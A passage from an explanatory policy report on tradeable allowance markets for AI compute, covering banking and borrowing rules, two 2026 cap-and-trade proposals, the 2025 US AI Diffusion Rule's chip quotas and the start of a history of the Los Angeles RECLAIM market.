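# Banking, borrowing and price controls in tradeable compute allowance markets

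## How allowance markets work and why the timing of use matters

In an allowance market, or cap-and-trade system, a regulator limits the total amount of some activity and firms settle among themselves how much of it each one does. The best-known examples limit greenhouse gases. *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026), the status report of the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments, lists 41 systems in force, which cover 26 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions.

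Researchers and policy writers have recently proposed markets like those for emissions allowances to cover compute, the calculation that goes into training and running AI models. Emissions markets have rules that let firms move their use from one year to another or that keep allowance prices within limits. Banking, which lets firms save allowances for later years, is the most doubtful of these rules for compute. A developer could save its allowances for several years, then use them all on a training run larger than a single year's quota would cover, and still comply with the cap.

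### Caps, allowances and surrender

The regulator first sets a cap, the total number of allowances it will issue for a period. An allowance is a tradeable right to use one unit of the capped quantity, such as a tonne of CO2. Firms get allowances free or buy them at auction, and then trade with one another. At the end of the period, each firm surrenders, or hands back, enough allowances to cover what it used. *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV* (Schennach, 1998) describes how this worked in the US Acid Rain Program, an early sulfur dioxide market with unlimited banking. Every generating unit had to carry a continuous emissions monitor, and the Environmental Protection Agency deducted allowances from the unit's account at the end of each year.

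Trading lowers the cost of meeting the cap. A firm that can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne will do so and sell the spare allowance to a firm whose own cuts would cost $80. *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2015), a survey of the economics, traces the general result to a 1972 analysis by Montgomery: every firm cuts until its last unit of reduction costs as much as an allowance, so the reductions happen wherever they are cheapest, and the regulator does not need to know any firm's costs.

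Firms surrender allowances only at set intervals and can time their use freely between those dates. The interval is three years in California and Québec and five in Tokyo, according to the World Bank and ICAP's *Emissions Trading in Practice* (2021), a handbook for regulators, though California also requires firms to surrender 30 percent of each year's obligation annually. A compute market with a three-year interval and no annual requirement would let a developer do three years' worth of training in the first few months, regardless of its rules on saving allowances.

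### The rules that add flexibility

Banking means saving unused allowances for a later period. The bank is all the allowances saved in a market at a given time. Most established carbon markets allow banking, as ICAP's *Banking and Borrowing* (2023) notes, because it rewards early emissions cuts and gives firms a reserve for when allowances run short. But if a recession leaves firms with more allowances than they need, banking also carries that surplus forward, which keeps the price down for years.

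Borrowing means using a future period's allowances now. Regulators mostly forbid it or limit it to small amounts. The World Bank and ICAP handbook points out that governments are poorly placed to judge which firms will be able to repay, and that the least solvent firms are likely to want to borrow the most. Firms that owe allowances also have a reason to lobby for a looser cap or an end to the market, since either would ease the burden of repaying.

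A regulator can allow banking or borrowing but still discourage or limit it. A trading ratio sets how many allowances from one period a firm needs to cover one unit used in another. Flow control makes saved allowances worth less when the bank is large. Past some threshold, a firm might have to surrender two saved allowances for one unit of use. A holding limit is the most allowances one firm may own. California sets its limit at a tenth of the first 25 million tonnes of the annual budget plus 2.5 percent of the rest, which comes to about 9.4 million allowances for a budget of 300 million. The limit is meant to stop any one firm from cornering the market, and firms get a limited exemption for allowances they need to cover their own emissions.

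Other rules target the price. Under a hard price ceiling, the regulator sells unlimited extra allowances at a set price, so the price cannot go higher but total use can exceed the cap. Under a soft price ceiling, it releases a limited reserve of extra allowances at that price, and once these run out the price can rise further. A price floor is the lowest price at which the regulator will sell, so it does not stop firms from trading with each other for less. Hasegawa and Salant point out that if allowances trade at 6 euros and the regulator sets a minimum of 15 for its auctions, the auctions fail to sell and firms go on trading old allowances for less than 15. To keep the market price at 15, the regulator would have to buy every allowance firms offered at that price.

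A market stability reserve withholds or releases allowances according to how many are banked, regardless of price.

### Saving in a market with two years

Suppose every firm in a market gets 100 allowances this year and 100 next year, demand is growing, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Each allowance that every firm saves raises this year's price by $1, because fewer are on offer, and lowers next year's price by $1.

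| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances issued per firm | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Use per firm without banking | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Price without banking | $60 | $150 | |
| Use per firm with banking | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Price with banking | $100 | $110 | |

Without banking, an allowance costs $60 this year and $150 next year. Once the regulator permits saving, no firm wants to sell an allowance for $60, because at 10 percent interest the money would grow to only $66 in a year, well below next year's $150 price. So firms save allowances, and the two prices move towards each other. Firms stop once each has saved 40 allowances, because the price is then $100 this year and $110 next year, which are worth the same at that interest rate. Each firm still uses 200 allowances over the two years, as it would have without banking, but its use in the second year is 40 percent above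 that year's quota.

The general rule is that firms save when they expect the price to rise faster than the rate of interest, and their saving removes the difference. While anyone is banking,

price today = expected price next year ÷ (1 + interest rate).

Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse's *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking* (1996) showed that firms free of profit regulation bank allowances when the price rises at the rate of interest, but not when it rises more slowly. A slower rise is possible because firms can save allowances for later but, without borrowing, cannot use future allowances early. If firms can also borrow, the price rises at exactly the rate of interest, a result Hasegawa and Salant credit to Rubin's *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (1996).

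When firms can bank compute allowances, today's allowance price depends on what they believe about future caps, so a rumour in 2027 about the 2030 rules can move the market. The cap's yearly schedule also has much less effect on when firms use compute. In Schennach's model of the Acid Rain Program, which issued more allowances in its early phase than later, emissions depend on the total number of early allowances and not on how they are spread across those years, as long as the bank never runs out. A regulator that allows free banking therefore controls total use over the years, while firms decide the timing.

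### What a compute allowance could count

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the number of FLOP used to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, would be the speedometer reading. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to count FLOP. One uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. The other multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

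An allowance for a set number of FLOP is the closest compute equivalent to an allowance for a tonne of CO2. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes FLOP allowances for inference, the running of finished models for users. Chip-hours would be easier to audit because cloud companies already bill by them, but newer chips do more work per hour, so a saved chip-hour would gain value with each generation of hardware. Converting everything into H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as a number of H100 chips, would prevent this gain.

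A regulator could also issue allowances for chips themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses auctioned, tradeable permits to build compute and robots, an idea from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. An allowance could instead cover a share of a firm's compute, such as the right to use one percent of it for training. Shares are awkward to bank because one percent of a firm's compute in 2027 may be far less than one percent in 2030, and the regulator would have to specify which amount a saved allowance covers.

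FLOP and chip-hours measure a flow of use, while chips are a stock that yields new use every hour. A developer can save an unspent FLOP allowance for later but cannot recover an idle hour on a chip, so it cannot save up computation under a limit on chips. It can at most move its chips from other work, rent more from other owners, and put them all on one run. Unused permits to buy chips could still accumulate and lead to a sudden jump in the stock. The holder of saved FLOP allowances needs enough hardware to use them. Using four years' worth in one year takes about four times as many chips as steady use would.

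Unlike a tonne of CO2, a FLOP becomes more useful over time as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that puts the gain for language models at the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months. Compute adjusted for this gain is called effective compute. At that rate, an allowance saved for three years would provide as much effective compute as 16 allowances did when the regulator issued it.

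### What the cap is for

Christoph (2026) writes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, "Compute is not harm." It is a proxy for something else that a regulator wants to reduce, and whether saving allowances is dangerous depends on what that is.

A cap may aim to limit total compute use over the years. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut AI's electricity use and emissions, and to let universities and small companies earn money from being efficient. For emissions, a FLOP in 2027 does about as much damage as one in 2029. Inference also matters a lot here, because although each answer takes very little compute, all the answers over a model's life can use far more than its training did.

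A different aim is to limit the largest training run. A model's capabilities depend in large part on how much compute went into training it, and some abilities appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten separate runs of 10^25 FLOP are therefore not equivalent to one run of 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act follows this logic in presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risk. The Act does not ban models above that threshold, but it imposes duties such as testing and incident reporting. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because developers now get gains from longer reasoning at the time of use and from data generated by other models.

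The cap may also exist to limit the pace of progress. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A regulator with this purpose cares about how much changes from one year to the next, and many medium-sized runs in a year can bring as much change as a single giant run.

Economists draw the same distinction between pollutants. CO2 does harm as it accumulates, so the date of release matters little. The harm from other pollutants depends on how much is in the air at one time. For those, Hasegawa and Salant report, Kling and Rubin showed in 1997 that unrestricted banking and borrowing meets the target for total emissions at the lowest cost to firms but almost surely gets the timing wrong. Kling and Rubin suggested that the result could even be worse than no regulation, and they proposed a trading ratio to correct the timing. If firms discount the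 future at 5 percent a year, a banked allowance becomes 1.05 allowances the next year, and a firm that borrows one must return 1.05. The ratio rewards saving because the firms in their analysis tend to pollute too much too early. A regulator worried about a late burst of compute would do the reverse and make saved allowances shrink.

Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, extended the method to pollutants that accumulate. They conceded that setting the ratio correctly requires a great deal of information, and that a regulator might prefer to issue the right number of allowances each period and forbid both banking and borrowing. Under a simpler test from a 2001 model by Yates and Cronshaw, the regulator should allow trade across time only if the harm from one more unit rises less steeply than the cost of cutting one more. For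 compute, we can only guess at both slopes, but anyone who fears a single very large run already believes that the harm rises steeply.

Banking raises the fear of a surge, which here means the use of far more than one period's quota in a single period. Developers would have a strong motive to save allowances for one. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If demand for allowances grew at anything like that rate under a flat cap, their price without banking would rise faster than any ordinary rate of interest. But competition discourages saving, since a developer that holds its allowances for three years may lose its lead. How much firms would bank is therefore hard to predict.

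If the cap exists to limit total use, a surge does little harm, because it is offset by lower use in earlier years and the total over the years is the same. If the cap exists to limit the largest training run, a surge defeats it, but ordinary trade might too, because one developer could buy most of a single year's allowances without any banking. Limiting the largest run requires a per-run ceiling, which restricts the compute of any single training run, whatever allowances its developer holds. A per-run ceiling would not protect a cap meant to limit pace, since a developer could spend its saved allowances on twenty permitted runs in one year. The risk to a cap on pace grows with the number of allowances saved. A few weeks' worth would barely raise the year's total, while three years' worth could quadruple it.

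## Two proposals of 2026 to cap and trade AI compute

Two proposals from early 2026 would create allowance markets for AI compute. Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference, mainly to save electricity and help smaller companies. Joel Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum in February, would cap the largest training runs. Bornstein and Bedi would let firms bank allowances but do not analyse the effects, and Christoph sets no rule on banking.

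### Why Bornstein and Bedi cap inference

Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all the compute used to develop AI would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Their scheme therefore exempts training and covers only inference, the compute that firms use to serve customers. They argue that inference accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions, and it also brings in most of the revenue of companies such as OpenAI. They estimate that an average exchange with a chatbot running on a half-trillion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, their figure for OpenAI, that comes to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. They put the largest training runs at close to 10^27 FLOP.

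Inference is also the least regulated use of compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of possible rules for inference, describes existing compute governance as covering training thoroughly and inference "glancingly". But a cap on inference alone gives firms a reason to move chips into training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the opposite shift. It would limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of compute, which would leave more for serving customers.

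Bornstein and Bedi would give firms their allowances free, because they expect that firms would otherwise move to countries without a cap. They call this "AI leakage", after the carbon leakage that worries climate regulators.

### An allocation that grows with output

Each firm's allocation follows a formula from carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

In a carbon market, output might be tonnes of steel and the benchmark the CO2 that an efficient steelmaker emits per tonne. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi suggest counting the FLOP a firm uses as its output and setting the benchmark in watts per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it for a firm that runs on hydropower, for example, or lower it for one that relies on fossil fuels. The allowances are thus for power, and the number of FLOP a firm can get from them depends on its efficiency:

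permitted FLOP = allowances ÷ the firm's own watts per FLOP.

Suppose a firm's output is 100 units of compute, the benchmark is 1 watt per unit and the assistance factor is 1. The firm gets 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 watts per unit, it can run its 100 units and sell 20 allowances. If it needs 1.25 watts, it has to buy 25 more.

If the firm's output doubles to 200 units, its allocation doubles too, and the formula does not fix the total for all firms. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as firms become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. But the chip improvements that lower the benchmark also let a firm get more FLOP from each watt. If the benchmark and the firm's own watts per FLOP both halve, the firm can use as many FLOP as before. Total power can even rise. If output doubles and the benchmark falls by 30 percent, the regulator issues 40 percent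 more allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programs, in which firms earn credits for staying below a baseline and total emissions can rise as an industry grows. On its own, their formula is closer to a credit program. The EU and California also use benchmarks to allocate free allowances, but they cap the total separately. A compute regulator could do the same and reduce every firm's allocation proportionally whenever the total under the formula exceeded the cap.

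Measuring output in FLOP also means that a developer would receive fewer allowances after becoming more efficient. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that FLOP are an unstable base for a tax, because a more efficient model can produce the same 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with half the computation. In Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a developer that made this improvement would have spare allowances for a year, but its next allocation would then halve. Their main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that cut the cost of training and inference while US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. It did so partly by running only some of a model's parameters for each token, a saving that would shrink its allocation under the scheme. A regulator could count tokens instead, but firms could then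 earn allowances by making answers longer.

### What the equilibrium results establish

To show that the scheme reduces computation, Bornstein and Bedi model a firm that gets better performance from more FLOP, with diminishing returns, and pays a constant cost for each one. If the firm uses x units, its payoff is

u = −x^(−k) − ax,

where a is the cost per unit. The term x^(−k) stands for the model's error, and k controls how quickly the error shrinks as x grows. Without a cap, the firm does best by using

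x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With a cap, every unit it uses also costs it an allowance that it could have sold at price b, so it uses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

For k = 1 and a = 0.01, a firm without a cap uses 10 units. An allowance price of 0.03 raises the full cost of a unit to 0.04 and cuts the firm's use to 5. The number of free allowances does not affect this choice, only whether the firm gains or loses from the scheme overall. In this example, the firm gains if it gets free allowances for more than about 6.7 units.

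The proof that firms use fewer FLOP assumes a given price, so a tax of 0.03 per unit would reduce their use by the same amount. In a market, the price depends on how many allowances the regulator issues. If every firm were like the one in the example and received 10 allowances, no firm would need to buy any, the price would fall to zero and each would go on using 10 units. The price reaches 0.03 only if the regulator issues 5 allowances per firm. Every firm is then worse off by this measure than without the cap, because none has surplus allowances to sell.

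The allocation formula also weakens the effect of the price. If the regulator bases each year's allocation on the previous year's output, a firm at the benchmark that runs one more unit gives up an allowance now but receives an extra one next year. With the price steady at 0.03 and interest at 10 percent, the net cost of that unit's allowance is slightly under 0.003. The firm in the example would then use about 8.9 units instead of 5.

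### Adding a second year

Bornstein and Bedi's framework lets firms bank any number of surplus allowances for future periods, with no expiry date. Their analysis covers a single year, so, as they note, it leaves banking out. The programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper under a new title, *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, with an abstract that still proposes cap-and-trade.

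Suppose the model has a second year. The firm in the example holds 8 allowances, needs 5 and can sell the other 3 for 0.03 each. If it expects a price of 0.04 next year and the interest rate is 10 percent, a saved allowance is worth about 0.036 today, so the firm saves the 3. It also cuts its own use slightly, to about 4.6 units, because it cannot save an allowance it uses now. If it expects a price of only 0.032, a saved allowance is worth 0.029 today, so it sells the 3.

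Like saved chip-hours, saved power allowances would gain value as chips improved. If the power needed for a FLOP falls by 20 percent in a year, an allowance saved for that year covers 25 percent more FLOP. (The regulator would first have to turn power into energy, since a firm cannot store an unused megawatt. One megawatt for a full year is 8,760 megawatt-hours.)

Linking allocations to past output discourages firms from saving allowances by producing less. If a firm at the benchmark forgoes one unit of output this year, it banks one more allowance but receives one fewer next year, so it gains nothing. Firms would therefore bank mostly allowances saved through efficiency gains.

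A firm could still use those savings to cover a surge in output, which would then raise its later allocations. Suppose a firm gets 100 allowances for 100 units of output and buys chips that need half as much power. It runs the same 100 units, surrenders 50 allowances and banks the other 50. The next year it receives another 100 and has 150, enough for 300 units. If it uses them all and the benchmark has not changed, its allocation for the third year is 300. A regulator could reduce this effect by excluding any use covered by saved allowances from the firm's measured output.

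For a cap meant to reduce emissions, the surge matters less than the permanent increase in allowances that follows it. Saved allowances would not help a developer carry out a giant training run, because the scheme does not require allowances for training.

### Christoph's risk-weighted allowances

Christoph would apply the cap to training. A regulator would decide which runs are "high-stakes", using compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability, and would cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would get tradeable allowances, measured in units of compute, which Christoph calls permits. Random audits and rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion, without the regulator watching every run in real time.

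The number of allowances a run requires would depend on a risk multiplier, which the regulator would set using independent evaluations. Developers with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer allowances per unit of compute than developers with weak safeguards. Christoph wants to make safety a cost that firms can reduce by spending on evaluation, security and safeguards. The article compares this to the rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets.

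Christoph gives no numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. A run that uses 100 units of compute would require 80 allowances at a multiplier of 0.8 and 200 at a multiplier of 2. The cap therefore limits compute weighted by risk. If the regulator issues 1,000 allowances, developers can use 1,250 units when all of them have a multiplier of 0.8, but only 500 when all have a multiplier of 2. A general improvement in safety ratings would let the industry train more unless the regulator issued fewer allowances. Without a per-run ceiling, one developer with a good rating could put all 1,250 units into one model.

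Auction revenue would fund audits and evaluation in countries that lack them. In *AI 2040*, the revenue from compute permits would instead go to citizens as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a basic income.

If Christoph's allowances could be banked, developers could save them easily, because runs below the high-stakes threshold need none. A developer could spend three years on smaller runs, keep every allowance it had bought and then use them all at once. Christoph warns that developers may split up workloads to stay below the threshold. With banking, this would let them avoid the cap now and build up allowances for a larger run later. Random audits would have a similar weakness, because a developer that understated its use without being caught would keep allowances it should have surrendered.

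### How a multiplier should apply to saved allowances

Suppose a developer has a multiplier of 1 and saves 300 allowances, enough for 300 units of compute. An evaluation then finds that the developer's safeguards are poor, and its multiplier rises to 2. The saved allowances still cover 300 units if the regulator applies the old multiplier, but only 150 if it applies the new one.

Keeping the old multiplier would encourage developers to save as many allowances as possible before an evaluation they expected to do badly in. It would also make trading difficult, because each allowance would carry the multiplier of whoever had saved it, and a developer with a poor rating could get around that rating by buying allowances from one with a good rating. Using the current multiplier avoids both problems and better fits Christoph's description, in which the multiplier changes how many allowances a developer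 needs but leaves the allowance itself unchanged.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts the Basel rules on bank capital to AI, also relies on current risk. Its measure scales a model's effective training compute by how autonomous the model is and how far its influence reaches. A coordinator would recalculate the result whenever that reach changed.

A developer with a poor evaluation would not lose the value of its saved allowances, because it could sell them at the market price. A rival with a multiplier of 1 could buy the 300 allowances and use them for 300 units, while a rival with a multiplier of 0.8 could use them for 375. The multiplier would therefore tend to move saved allowances to developers with better ratings, but it would not stop one of those developers from surging.

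A favourable evaluation would make a surge larger. If the first developer's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5, its 300 saved allowances would cover 600 units. The regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum multiplier of 1 for saved allowances and keeping the discount for newly issued ones. It would only need to record the year it issued each allowance, not the allowance's past owners or their ratings.

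The way the regulator scores risk can also affect whether developers save allowances. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* defines autonomy relative to the most autonomous system observed so far, so a model's score falls when a rival builds a more autonomous one. If Christoph's multiplier worked this way, a developer planning a model of a given autonomy could reduce the number of allowances it needed by waiting. A fixed scale would remove that reason to save allowances.

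Applying the current multiplier still leaves one incentive to hurry. A developer that expects a bad evaluation can use its 300 allowances on a 300-unit run before the evaluation, because afterwards they would cover only 150 units. To prevent this, the regulator could set the final multiplier after evaluating the finished model. If that multiplier were 2, the developer would owe 600 allowances and would have to find another 300, possibly when few were for sale. A modest bank of saved allowances would be useful insurance against a bad result. But requiring more allowances afterwards cannot undo a training run, so a regulator that feared the run itself would also have to require an evaluation before it began.

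## The US chip-export quotas of January 2025

Neither proposal has become law, but the United States has already written compute quotas into its export regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import between 2025 and 2027. Buyers could not trade these quotas. Large buyers could in effect carry unused quota forward, while small buyers lost it at the end of each calendar year. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before its main requirements applied.

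### The limits for countries and companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), counts chips by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

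Buyers based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan and Britain, faced few limits at home. Exports to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau would normally be refused. Every other country, including India and Switzerland, got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for the three years from 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve export licences until a country reached its quota, then refuse them. A country could get up to twice as much by giving the US government security assurances.

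Data-centre companies that met strict security standards could apply for a separate quota in each country where they operated. These company quotas were much larger and rose over time.

| Quarter | Company quota per country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s | Increase in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
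| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 50,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 50,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 Q1–Q4 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 50,000 |

Each figure is the total a company could have installed by that date, including everything it had bought earlier under the rule, so adding up the rows would count the same chips several times. The bureau estimated the cluster size that the most advanced models would need and chose these levels to keep each company about 12 months behind it. But several approved companies could operate in one country, and their chips did not count towards the country's quota, so the rule set no overall cap for a country or for the world.

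American and allied companies could apply for a broader approval that let them place up to 25 percent of their computing power outside the United States and its 18 partners, and up to 7 percent in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Brazil, or 140,000 if it doubled its total. Under a share limit, a company has no unused allowance to save, because the limit depends only on how much computing power it owns at the time.

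Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. The bureau counted only licensed chips against the country quotas, so these orders did not reduce those quotas.

### How unused quota carried over

The country and company quotas were cumulative, so whatever a buyer left unused stayed available until the end of 2027, as if it had been banked automatically. The allowance for small orders, by contrast, reset every January. A buyer that took the maximum each year would have received about 5,100 H100s by the end of 2027, while one that ordered nothing until 2027 could have received only 1,700.

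The country quota is 790 million TPP for the whole three years, because the rule's binding text counts licences cumulatively from 2025. The preamble also applies the 790 million to the whole period in one place, but in another it describes the bureau adding up the chips licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". If the count restarted every year, a country could import 2.37 billion TPP over the three years, or about 150,000 H100s.

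Waiting was riskier under a country quota than under a company quota. All the unapproved buyers in a country shared its 50,000 H100s, and if one of them ordered the full amount in 2025, the others would get nothing beyond small orders. A buyer could not reserve a share either, since a licence required a firm purchase order and generally lapsed after a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard showing how much of each country's quota had been used, so buyers could have rushed to order as it ran out. An approved company had its quota to itself and could safely wait, much as a firm with banked allowances can.

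Even an approved company could be sure of its unused quota only until the end of 2027, because the bureau set no figures for later years and promised to review them annually. A company with unused quota in late 2027 would have had good reason to order chips before the new figures came out.

### A company that buys nothing until 2027

Suppose two approved companies operate in the same country. The first buys as many H100s as its quota allows at the start of every quarter. The second buys nothing for two years and then orders 320,000 in January 2027. Both run their chips continuously at 40 percent of top speed, so each chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. A third company receives FLOP allowances each year equal to the first company's use that year, and banks them all until 2027.

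| Computation in units of 10^27 FLOP | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys chips every quarter | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Buys all its chips in January 2027 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Banks FLOP allowances until 2027 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The second company catches up with the first in chips, but it never recovers the 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP it could have performed in the first two years. If unused quota had lapsed each quarter, the second company could have bought only 50,000 chips in 2027 and would have remained far behind. The third company loses no computation by waiting and can use 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP in one year, almost twice as much as either of the others. It needs about 585,000 H100s to do so.

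Carrying over a cumulative chip quota is therefore much less dangerous than banking FLOP allowances. On any date, a company that has waited can own no more chips than one that has bought steadily, so waiting does not allow a larger training run. But the company that waited goes from no chips to 320,000 in one quarter, and several companies doing this at once would greatly speed up the growth of a country's computing power. A regulator worried about pace could limit how many chips a company may add each quarter, whatever its unused quota.

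A chip quota also does not directly limit the size of a training run, because a developer can run the same chips for longer. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, a country's entire basic quota, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months and more than 6 × 10^26 in a year. The rule set no limit on the compute used in a training run. For most models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it required a licence to export unpublished weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output.

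### Quotas on chips compared with quotas on use

Because chips last for years, a constant annual quota would let computation grow. A country importing 50,000 H100s every year would have 150,000 by the third year, and its annual computation would be triple that of the first. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this by limiting the installed base, meaning the chips that buyers had received under the quota and still had in place. Chips that failed, left the country or went to another owner stopped counting, so a buyer at its limit could replace them.

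A regulator that limits installed chips still can't be sure of total computation, which depends on how hard and how long owners run each chip. But chips are easier to count than FLOP. Exporters had to submit purchase orders with their licence applications, and approved companies had to report their inventories twice a year. A FLOP quota would require records of how every covered chip was used between those reports. It would also have to cover chips that companies already owned, whereas the country quotas did not count chips exported before 2025.

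Measuring a quota in TPP or H100-equivalents removes most of the incentive to wait for newer chips. A chip with twice the TPP of an H100 uses twice as much quota, so 790 million TPP would cover about 25,000 of them.

But TPP leaves out a chip's energy use and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data in and out of memory. Bandwidth matters enough that the same rule required officials reviewing certain chip exports to China to check it as well as TPP. A company that waited until 2027 might therefore still have got more useful work from its quota. A company that had filled its quota with older chips could sell them to make room for new ones, but the buyer would usually need its own authorisation, and the old chips would remain in use.

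### Objections and rescission

Some of the opposition concerned how the rule ranked countries. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from an Indian defence research institute, objects that the rule put Singapore, a trusted US partner, in the same group as Yemen. The two countries also had the same basic quota, although Singapore is a major centre for data and finance. The *Federal Register* entry for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) records 67 public comments.

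In an ordinary allowance market, trade would solve part of this problem, because Singapore could buy whatever Yemen did not need. That works for CO2, which does the same harm wherever a firm emits it. The chip quotas were meant to control where chips ended up, so a chip in one country could not simply stand in for a chip in another. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the security concern that cloud companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that each new site abroad adds a way for chips to reach countries the United States wants to keep them from.

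The Trump administration rescinded the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections would have applied equally if unused quota had expired every year. Since the quotas never took full effect, there is no evidence of how many companies would have waited.

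The bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule but took another 18 months to repeal it. A copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still has instructions for exporting to countries with a TPP quota. When the quotas ended, a company that had planned to buy its chips in 2027 lost nothing, because it had paid nothing for the quotas and no longer faced a limit. In an allowance market, firms that had bought and saved allowances would have lost their money. The risk of repeal therefore gives firms a reason to use allowances early.

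On November 19, 2026, a rule formally repealed the quotas and set a quantity threshold of its own. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in a third country. Companies can evade quotas based on a chip's location in this way, but a FLOP allowance that the developer itself must surrender would also cover rented chips.

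The 12 million TPP threshold applies to the capacity a data centre provides, so a customer that rents nothing in one year gains no extra allowance in the next. It also doesn't limit how long customers can use that capacity. Running all year at 40 percent of top speed, that capacity, about 760 H100s, would perform just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that operate as one system count together towards the TPP threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Unconnected data centres count separately, so a customer could still rent capacity below the threshold at each of several sites and run a different job at each.

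## Markets without banking: southern California in 2000 and the EU in 2007

The simplest defence against a surge is to make every unused allowance expire, as the AI Diffusion Rule's quota for small orders did each January. Prices reached extremes in two emissions markets where allowances expired. The price of an allowance rose about tenfold in Los Angeles between 1999 and 2000, and fell to zero in the EU in 2007.

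### One-year allowances in Los Angeles

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) opened in 1994 to reduce smog in the Los Angeles area. It covered more than 350 refineries, power plants and factories that emitted nitrogen oxides, and aimed to cut their emissions from 105 tons a day to 27 by 2003. Each allowance covered one pound of nitrogen oxides in a particular year. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air…* (2002), the designers went no further towards banking than a system of two overlapping cycles because they were concerned about peak ozone levels.

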